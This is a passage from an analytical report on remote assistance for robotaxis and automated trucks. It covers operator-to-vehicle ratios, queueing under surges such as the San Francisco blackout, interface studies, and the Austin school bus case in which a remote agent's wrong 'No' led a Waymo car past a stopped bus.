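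It is less clear how using recorded clips affected the results. A person watching a clip can't speak to the worker or ask for another camera angle, and nothing bad happens if they are wrong. Mutzenich cites one study in which people remembered hazards better when they controlled the driving, and another in which passive viewers detected hazards faster than people who were driving.

The choice of scenes probably made the task too easy. Mutzenich filmed 90 clips for the headset experiment but discarded 22 because she needed to score the answers and the correct one was contentious. Those discarded scenes may be much like the ones that lead an ADS to request help. The DLR team deliberately chose routine situations, and cautions that complex or unfamiliar ones may reduce awareness more.

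The headset and DLR experiments also began after the vehicle had stopped, so they are evidence about answering requests. The hazard-cue study is closer to monitoring, because people watched moving traffic and could brake. But its clips lasted only 30 seconds each and more than half contained a hazard, whereas a remote monitor might watch for hours before the ADS makes a dangerous mistake.

None of these experiments had a control group inside a vehicle. Researchers could seat one person in the robotaxi at the roadworks and another at a remote desk, stop both at the same moment and ask them the same questions. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the poor performance in Mutzenich's online experiment came from watching on a screen, because someone in the driver's seat might also fail to remember the colour of the lines at the side of the road. The DLR ratings averaged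 6 on a scale from −5 to 13, which is above the midpoint, but nobody has established how a safety driver would rate the same scene, or how often people who give that rating then make the wrong decision.

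## How one operator's attention is shared among many vehicles

One person can answer requests from dozens of automated vehicles if few of them need help at the same moment. This can work well on an ordinary day but fail when a single event, such as a power cut, makes hundreds of vehicles request help together. Continuous monitoring is much harder to share, because a person looking at one video feed isn't looking at the others.

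### Watching several vehicles or answering a queue

A person remotely monitoring nine vehicles has nine video feeds to scan. If each glance takes one second, each feed goes unwatched for eight seconds at a time, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 107 metres. The person may notice a sudden movement out of the corner of an eye, but the pedestrian in the Tempe crash was visible on the car's video for only about two seconds.

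With a request queue, the ADS sends a request, software assigns it to a free assistant, and the assistant answers and becomes available to another vehicle, so nobody has to scan the feeds. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes such a "work assignment pool". Tesla told Markey that its operators watch a queue of help requests and can't connect to cars at will, because software assigns each connection.

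Adding vehicles also affects the two arrangements differently. Each extra vehicle an operator monitors lengthens the gaps between glances at any one of them, so the risk of missing an error rises steadily. When assistants answer requests from a queue, extra vehicles barely lengthen waits until requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, and then waits grow quickly.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

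Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, *NT*, which is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone, and the interaction time, *IT*, which is how long the operator spends on it each time:

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

While the operator deals with one vehicle, *NT*/*IT* others can run unattended, where *NT* (neglect time) is how long a vehicle drives between requests and *IT* (interaction time) is how long each request takes. The fan-out, the total number of vehicles one operator can handle, is therefore *NT*/*IT* + 1. If a robotaxi drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 1,200/30 + 1, or 41.

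For a monitor, the neglect time is how long they can look away before it is too late to correct an error that the ADS has missed. That may be only a couple of seconds. The example times in this table are invented.

| Work | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering occasional requests | 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 41 |
| Answering a request at every few junctions | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 |
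| Watching for errors the ADS misses | 2 seconds | 1 second | 3 |

The formula assumes that each vehicle needs attention just as the operator finishes with another. Real requests bunch together, so some vehicles have to wait even when the operator has enough time on average. The formula also leaves out breaks and the time an operator needs to take in a new scene. In the DLR experiment, accepting a request and drawing a path around a parked vehicle took about 58 seconds in all, which would cut the fan-out of 41 to about 22.

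Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a company that assigned each operator that many vehicles would have vehicles waiting much of the time. This matters more in some places than others, since a robotaxi can wait a minute at the kerb without causing problems but not in the middle of a junction.

### What Waymo's staffing allows

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. Even if every agent worked without pause, the average vehicle could have an agent's attention for at most 2.3% of the time, or 84 seconds an hour.

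The limit on attention per car is higher if only driving time is counted. Waymo's fleet covered more than four million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, the cars spent about 267,000 hours a week on the road, a little over half of the fleet's total hours. The agents could then give each car at most about 159 seconds of attention per hour of driving, or 4.4% of the time. They had at most about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides.

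These limits don't show how much help the cars need. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo told him that the raw number of requests isn't a meaningful measure, because the ADS resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check them without the figures.

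Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that type of work, so not all 70 agents can take every request. The 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members handle collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by August, so unless Waymo had added agents, they had less time for each car.

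Cruise suspended its driverless service in October 2023. The following month, Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said that remote assistants were helping its cars 2–4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each car needed help 3% of the time, an assistant would have been busy for 45–60% of a shift. Vogt said the company had overstaffed on purpose to handle local bursts of demand, and expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car. These figures are three years old and describe different software, so they are a poor guide to what robotaxis need now.

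The New York Times reported a much higher staffing figure for Cruise, 1.5 workers per vehicle. Vogt said this figure appeared to include people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars.

Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles likewise leaves out most of the people who keep its fleet running, because it counts only agents on duty, not all those employed. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40-hour weeks, or roughly one for every 10 vehicles, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A ratio is informative only if readers know which jobs it covers and whether it counts one shift or the whole payroll.

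### Why averages fail when vehicles need help together

A shared pool of agents is efficient when vehicles need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 agents are busy, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. A staff of 70 is more than seven standard deviations above the average, so the pool would almost never run out.

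That calculation assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. A double-parked van in Phoenix doesn't make a robotaxi in Atlanta more likely to request help, but a power cut turns off every traffic signal in a district. Because the vehicles there all run the same software, they are likely to have trouble with the same situation at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The past year's average demand is then almost useless for predicting demand in the next ten minutes.

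If 800 vehicles requested help at once, each request took 30 seconds, and all 70 agents were free, the agents would clear 70 requests every 30 seconds. The last vehicles would wait five and a half minutes for an agent and get their answers six minutes after asking. The average wait for an agent would be about two minutes and 37 seconds.

The delay lasts much longer if the cause persists. Suppose each of the 800 vehicles drives for two minutes after an answer and then needs help at another junction. The fan-out is 5, so 70 agents can keep up with 350 vehicles. At any moment about 280 vehicles are driving, 70 are getting help and the other 450 are waiting. Each vehicle waits more than three minutes for every two it drives. Serving all 800 without delay would take 160 agents, even if the requests were evenly spaced.

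If each of the 800 cars had carried a safety driver, 800 people would have been available to deal with the junctions. Employing them would have cost far more on every other day of the year, but sharing remote staff among the cars removes that spare capacity.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and wait for the answer.

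Waymo (2026) described that evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on emergency and transit records. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours |
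| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on the way delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
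| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest volume of incident reports |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving itself away, and in the rest Waymo had to retrieve the car manually. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

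It is unclear how long cars waited for an agent. The commission's judge asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave the number of stops and not their durations. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 hours. Some of that time was unrelated to remote assistance, because the count can include cars held up by congestion or another driver, but many stops may have lasted much longer than two minutes.

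The long waits the city recorded were on Waymo's hotline for first responders, not in the queue of requests from cars. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the cars and the hotline. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor texted the company.

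Remote staffing therefore contributed to the jams, by Waymo's own account, though the number of stops it caused is unknown. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the queue, but Waymo also chose to have its cars stand in the road while they waited, so slow answers led to blocked junctions.

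Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, discusses that choice in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He would classify the system as Level 4 if it kept moving safely or reached a minimal risk condition while it waited for help. He argues that the jams show why SAE's definition of that condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could perhaps count a stop in the middle of a junction as a minimal risk condition.

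Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. A power cut can therefore increase the number of requests while weakening the connection that carries them. Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests, and it is unclear how much poor connections added to the delay.

### What Waymo changed after the outage

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there can then account for the blackout when they reach a dark signal, so they send fewer requests. This lengthens the neglect time used to calculate fan-out.

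At the March hearing, company representatives said they had also given hotline staff more training and created a system to triage problems. They declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say when the company would have more capacity. Triage could shorten the wait for an ambulance blocked by a robotaxi, but only by making someone else wait longer.

Reducing requests is probably the most effective of these changes, because no affordable number of agents could cover every car in a city at once. But it also removes human confirmations, which Waymo says it introduced "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The ADS may then misjudge a dark signal at a junction that an agent would previously have looked at, though this risk is small if the ADS handles dark signals as well as the company believes.

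Marking a blackout also helps only with blackouts. An earthquake or flood might leave the signals working and raise a different question that no one at Waymo has prepared for. In those cases, an alert for any sudden rise in requests would be more useful than one tied to dark signals.

### The traffic jams of 4 July 2026

Six and a half months later, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. When they left, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed a tow. KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. According to Small, some people were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

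The robotaxis weren't the only cause of the July 4th traffic jam in San Francisco. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Uber had sent a letter blaming Waymo for several obstructions, but the article also pointed to the large number of people who drove to the show. Uber competes with Waymo for riders, so its letter is weak evidence of how much of the jam Waymo caused. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that its roadside assistance team had worked quickly to clear the cars.

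Much less is known about the remote staff's part in these jams than in the outage. In its statement, Waymo credited the roadside team and did not mention remote assistants. It is unclear what the cars requested, how long they waited for answers or whether the queue was overloaded. Waymo said it was always looking for ways to cope better with major disruptions, without identifying any particular change.

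More remote assistants might have helped a car find a way around a closed road, but they could not have helped one that had an empty battery or was boxed in by traffic. Those cars needed a tow truck or space to move, and a crew bringing a truck had to get through the same jam. A fleet therefore also depends on how quickly its roadside crews can recover vehicles, and a crew may take far longer to recover a car than an assistant takes to handle a request. If a crew needs 30 minutes per car, five crews would take three hours to clear 30 cars.

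### Experiments with several vehicles on one desk

Waymo's experience is about answering requests. Researchers have also tested how people cope when they must keep several vehicles in view.

*Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) describes a control-room simulator study by the truck maker Scania and RISE, a Swedish research institute. Each of the 15 participants, all Scania employees, oversaw ten automated trucks driving between two depots, kept them evenly spaced and responded to alerts. In one event, a bathtub blocked part of the road and a truck requested permission to cross the side line to get past it. In another, a truck's sensors couldn't confirm that a puddle was safe to drive through, so the participant moved to a second desk with a steering wheel and drove the truck through it.

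Several participants said ten trucks were manageable as long as nothing else went wrong at the same time. They worried about problems with several trucks at once, or one problem that set off others. Several also missed incoming alerts and wanted the system to rank them so they would know when to drop one task for another. Some were bored after only an hour and a half. Switching between watching, advising and driving bothered them less than Andersson and colleagues had expected. The effort came mainly from solving the problems.

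These are mostly impressions from people who worked for the company, more than half of whom developed automated or remotely operated vehicles. Andersson and colleagues didn't vary the number of trucks, so the experiment can't show whether ten is too many. The missed alerts are still worrying in a test with only five planned events. Each alert's banner disappeared after a few seconds, but the alert stayed in a list until the participant dealt with it.

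*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues, 2023) examines how driving one vehicle remotely affects an operator's monitoring of the others. The researchers copied a control desk that the car-parts supplier Valeo uses for four vehicles. Sixteen people watched for a traffic jam on a vehicle's route, a low battery or a frozen camera picture, and called out a keyword when they noticed one. In half of the trials they also drove a simulated vehicle along a set course.

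In a study by Kalamkar and colleagues, people watching for low-battery alerts missed about a quarter more of them and took about a quarter longer to react when they were also driving remotely. Each alert stayed on the screen for five seconds and no two overlapped, so real work could be harder. Software could detect a low battery on its own, but the study used these alerts as stand-ins for events that a computer can't recognise. The result is a good reason to hand a vehicle that needs remote driving to a colleague, so that the monitor can keep watching the rest.

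In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University had 24 people each monitor fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. Participants watched videos side by side on a 50-inch screen, picked out any vehicle that was stuck and passed it to an imaginary second operator. Each vehicle had a problem that might need help about once every ten minutes, so a new problem came up every 200 seconds on average with three vehicles and every 67 seconds with nine. These problems lasted 51 seconds on average, so someone watching nine vehicles would have had one on the screen much of the time.

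A timer on the display showed how long a vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave its reason for stopping, such as a traffic light. The border around the video turned amber after ten seconds to warn that the vehicle might be stuck. In the last event of each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber warning for one vehicle. They expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help.

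People intervened more often without the amber border warning, both when the vehicle had a problem that might require help (p = 0.004) and when it was only waiting for something ordinary (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the vehicle had detected its own stop, and that a long stop looked more like a fault when the border didn't change. The warning therefore prevented some unnecessary interventions, but it also discouraged some that might have been needed.

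The missing warning always came at the end of a trial, so timing could explain part of the effect. People might have become more impatient, or more willing to act, after 15 minutes. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more often they intervened (r = 0.83), whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers, which took about 45 seconds and gave the monitor no sign of progress.

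An unnecessary intervention is a bigger problem when operators are shared among vehicles than when each car has its own safety driver. If a monitor sends a second operator to a robotaxi whose passenger is just loading a suitcase, that operator can't help anyone else for the next half-minute. During an outage, monitors who see hundreds of stopped vehicles might be tempted to add requests to a queue that is already too long.

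Participants relied above all on the text message. When it contained a request for help, they intervened 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. Software could have forwarded the explicit requests without missing the 8% that participants didn't act on. A human monitor's more important job is to catch messages that are wrong, and the experiment tested this only with vehicles that had already stopped. A monitor who has learned to trust the display would have little reason to look closely at a moving vehicle with a green border, even if its ADS had missed a pedestrian.

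## How the remote operator's answer is checked and carried out

The ADS checks a remote assistant's answer against what its sensors detect, then does the driving itself. This check works well when the assistant suggests a path that would hit something, but much less well when the assistant gives a wrong answer to a question the ADS couldn't settle on its own. For example, in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a remote agent's one-word answer led a Waymo car to drive past a school bus that was picking up students.

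### From the request to the movement

Motional described a typical session in its 2026 letter to Senator Markey. One of its robotaxis reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls and stops. It sends the remote centre a request that describes the situation and proposes a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked stretch. The ADS checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays stopped if it detects an object in the path.

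Other events can start a session. May Mobility's vehicles sometimes propose a manoeuvre outside the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance, and a person has to approve it. A Tesla passenger can ask for help and talk to the operator over two-way audio. Some of Waymo's requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. After a suspected collision, a Waymo car alerts an agent to confirm what happened, but it pulls over whether or not the agent confirms it.

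The form of the answer affects how much of it the ADS can check.

| Answer | Example | What the ADS can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "No, the bus's signals are not active" | Whether anything it detects is in the way |
| Correction to what the ADS perceives | "The object ahead is only a reflection" | Other objects, but not the one the operator has ruled out |
| Choice of a path the ADS proposes | "Pass the van on the left" | Obstacles, and whether the vehicle can make the turns |
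| Waypoints or a drawn path | A line through a gap in the cones | The same, plus whether the line is physically drivable |

To check a path, an ADS typically works out the space the vehicle will pass through and compares it with the current and predicted positions of everything it has detected. It repeats this as the vehicle moves, so it can still brake for a cyclist who appears halfway through. But an obstacle-free path can still lead into a dead end or break a traffic rule that the ADS hasn't recognised.

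The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, because its vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Motional gives no totals and doesn't describe the other 94%. Presumably a larger share of requests now concerns what a scene means, and the ADS has less information to check those answers against.

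### What each company allows

Six of the seven companies that answered Markey say their remote staff don't drive the vehicles. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort.

| Company | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Approve a choice the vehicle proposes, or suggest another |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop |
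| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, move a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way, lock or unlock doors and reboot systems; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |

Aurora built its trucks so that no one can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. Interiano compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. This design improves security, because an intruder who broke into the connection couldn't drive the truck either. May Mobility's agents also have no access to the controls, and the ADS can reject, adjust or delay what they suggest. The drawback is that someone has to travel to the vehicle if advice doesn't get it moving.

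Tesla allows remote driving mainly so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a Tesla employee or a first responder to reach it. Tesla told Markey that the highest speed for a takeover is 2 mph, but also that the car has to be stationary. Tesla's software limits acceleration and checks the vehicle's health. None of these safeguards would protect a pedestrian the operator hadn't noticed. The ADS might still brake, but Tesla didn't tell Markey whether it does.

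Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed the car takes about 11 seconds to cover 10 metres, while a vehicle approaching at 65 mph covers about 325 metres. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

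Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, that depends on whether the prompt goes to the planning software or straight to the controls, and Waymo didn't tell Markey which of the two receives it.

### Choosing a path, drawing one or relabelling an obstacle

Two laboratory experiments compared ways of giving the vehicle an answer. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people viewed a three-lane road from above and guided simulated vehicles through roadworks. They chose from up to three suggested paths, clicked a series of waypoints or drew a path by dragging the mouse. Between one and four vehicles requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through.

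Operators left the most requests unresolved when drawing paths, and the gap widened when four vehicles needed help. Vehicles spent the least time waiting for attention when operators chose from suggested paths, partly because this method took fewer steps. At the default zoom, each vehicle needed at least three choices of path, compared with seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn lines. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

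*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml) describes a test with 18 people at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Participants watched six real driving scenes, including junctions, narrow streets and roadworks, and answered with a pen on a touch screen. They went through all six scenes three times, using a different method each time. The methods were drawing a path, tapping waypoints, and relabelling the obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object, which researchers call "perception modification".

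The two studies used different tasks and slightly different workload scales, so the table can be used to compare methods within each study but not across the two.

| Method | Colley: workload | Colley: usability, 0–100 | Karlsruhe: workload | Karlsruhe: time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 | — | — |
| Set waypoints | 8.0 | 65 | 6.2 | 36 s |
| Draw a path | 9.7 | 58 | 6.9 | 34 s |
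| Relabel the obstacle | — | — | 5.0 | 28 s |

Colley and colleagues' participants ranked drawing last, whereas those in Karlsruhe liked waypoints least. The tools could explain this difference, since a pen suits sketching a short detour around one obstacle, while dragging a mouse along several hundred metres of road is awkward. In Karlsruhe, the differences in time were not statistically significant, but relabelling was significantly less demanding than the other two methods. Relabelling is also the answer the ADS is least able to check, because the operator is correcting the ADS's own perception.

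Neither study shows which method leads to the fewest wrong answers. Nick and colleagues measured time, workload and usability but not whether people chose the right label or path, and no vehicle acted on the answers. Colley and colleagues assumed that the ADS could already plan a workable path and lacked only the confidence or the legal permission to follow it. In a real request, every suggested path might be wrong. Operators would then need to reject them all and use another method, which they might overlook. One participant asked for a way to reverse the vehicle, although the interface always offered one.

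The simulated vehicle avoided collisions, and the software refused waypoints that would have required an impossibly sharp turn. But the vehicle followed the path it received without checking whether that path led out of the roadworks.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided road, in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped.

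The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car with nobody inside that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

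The ADS correctly stopped for the bus, and with no answer it might have stayed there until the stop arms folded. The remote agent therefore failed at the main job of remote assistance, which is to answer the ADS's questions correctly, rather than failing to notice an error the ADS had missed. The agent worked in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's centres in the Philippines. It also does not show that anyone at the scene would have done better, since five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus.

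The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the video, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's signals were off. The prompt may also have contributed because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would have made the answer easier to check. For example, if the ADS had already detected a school bus with high confidence, a "No" to the question of whether the vehicle was a school bus would have been a warning that the agent was mistaken.

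The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet named a probable cause. It opened the investigation in January 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), the agency has since added a case in which a Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

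Remote agents weren't responsible for every such case. Waymo had already recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles for a different fault, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it and drove on.

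Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the case on East Oltorf Street. The fix stopped the ADS from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. It presumably did little to help when an agent told the ADS that there were no active signals to wait for.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo installed it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It is unclear how many involved a remote agent. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is a good sign, although schools were on holiday for part of that time.

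### Which wrong answers the ADS can reject

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their ADS can refuse unsafe advice. Tesla instead described limits on what its operators can command.

The assurance is convincing when the ADS has its own evidence. For example, if an agent draws a path through a parked car, the sensors detect the car and the ADS can refuse to move. Waymo's most specific promise is of this kind. The company says that its ADS is supposed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that Waymo tests this in every software release.

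Correcting the ADS's perception is different, because the agent's answer has an effect only if it overrides the check. If an agent labels a detected object as free space and the ADS accepts the label, the vehicle is no longer protected against hitting that object, though it can still avoid everything else.

A yes-or-no answer can have the same effect. Suppose the ADS estimates the chance that a bus's signals are active as *p*, and agents answer wrongly in a share *e* of cases. After an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

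*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*))

The table assumes that agents are wrong 2% of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

| ADS's estimate before asking | Chance that the signals are active after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

An ADS with 99% confidence in its own estimate would have good reason to ignore the agent's answer, but little reason to request one. When the ADS has low confidence, the agent's answer largely determines its decision. Waymo hasn't explained how its software weighs an answer against its own estimate, or how confident the software was in the Austin car's case.

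A company could still build a better check for this kind of question. Waiting for a school bus might take a minute, while passing it could kill a child, so even a 16% chance that the signals are active is a reason to keep waiting. The ADS could also send the question to a second agent before driving on. If two agents each erred independently 2% of the time, both would be wrong in only one case in 2,500. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because they would see the same video and might make the same mistake. An option to answer "can't tell" would also help, if agents felt free to use it.

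Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. Speed helps when a car is blocking a junction, but a slow answer about a school bus does almost no harm. Agents who make a mistake lose their certification at once and must retrain before they take live requests again. Retraining may prevent later errors, but it happens after the vehicle has acted on the wrong answer.

A wrong answer doesn't switch off the rest of the ADS. Waymo noted in its recall report that cars passing a school bus could still detect and avoid people. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). But drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child can step out from where neither a driver nor a sensor can see clearly.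 In one of the 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. It is unclear whether an agent had answered a request in that case.

Outsiders can't tell how often an ADS acts on bad advice. Markey asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports, and Aurora, Nuro and Tesla described no incidents. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo's remote assistance covered training, working practices and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. It provides useful evidence about the agents' preparation, but little about how well the ADS catches their mistakes.

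### When the link fails or nobody answers

If the connection drops or nobody answers, a vehicle that has already stopped somewhere safe can stay there. A moving one has to find a place to stop. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's robotaxis can also pull over without help.

May Mobility's system guards against late answers by rejecting expired commands. The company has to choose how long a command remains valid, because a short limit discards good answers delayed by a slow connection, while a long one allows answers based on a scene that may have changed.

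Losing the link is more dangerous while a person is driving remotely, because the vehicle has to detect the loss and stop by itself. If a Tesla travelling at 10 mph took half a second to detect the loss, it would cover 2.2 metres before braking and about 1.1 metres more under hard braking. At 30 mph the total would be almost 17 metres, which is another good reason for Tesla's low speed limit.

A lost connection can also stop vehicles that didn't need help. Motional's vehicles come to a safe state when they lose contact, partly so that staff know what the fleet is doing. Nuro's do the same after a total loss of connection. If a mobile network failed across a district, these policies could stop many vehicles at about the same time. Letting the vehicles continue would avoid this, but none of them could reach a remote assistant.

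The control centre can fail too. If a centre has an outage, Waymo reassigns its requests to another. Zoox can transfer sessions between centres, bring in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis in service.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

These fallbacks depend on the vehicle finding a safe place to stop. A robotaxi stopped in a motorway lane could cause a crash, and one stopped in a narrow street could delay an ambulance. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that a driverless vehicle had blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin. Travis Pickford, an assistant police chief for the school district, feared the same could happen during an emergency at a school.

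A safety driver could have pulled forward or reversed as soon as the ambulance approached. A remote assistant first has to receive the request, understand the scene and suggest a path that the ADS will accept. The only way out might be over a kerb or across a solid line, which the ADS may reject. Tesla's remote driving could be quicker, though the operator would be manoeuvring close to people and emergency vehicles with a limited view. If neither method works, someone has to go to the car, and Motional may send field staff to do this.

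Sometimes the right response is to stop at once and move later. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the travel lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The student had minor injuries. Moving immediately could have put the student in more danger, but staying in the lane would have left the street partly blocked.

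Programming a vehicle to move whenever it is in the way would create other dangers. A feature of that kind led to the fault behind Waymo's recall, in which cars drove past school buses they should have waited for. An ADS that can't tell whether to wait for a bus or make room for an ambulance may have to ask a remote agent, and it will have little way to detect a wrong answer.

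## What regulators require of remote supervision

None of the laws described here appears to require a company to prove that its remote staff would notice an error as reliably as a safety driver. Most let a company remove the safety driver on the grounds that the ADS needs no supervisor, then add rules for the people who support it. Regulators set precise limits mainly for remote driving in Germany and for calls from emergency services in California.

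### Which laws apply in late 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 (DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A California State Assembly hearing paper (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same rules for remote staff to vehicles in public service.

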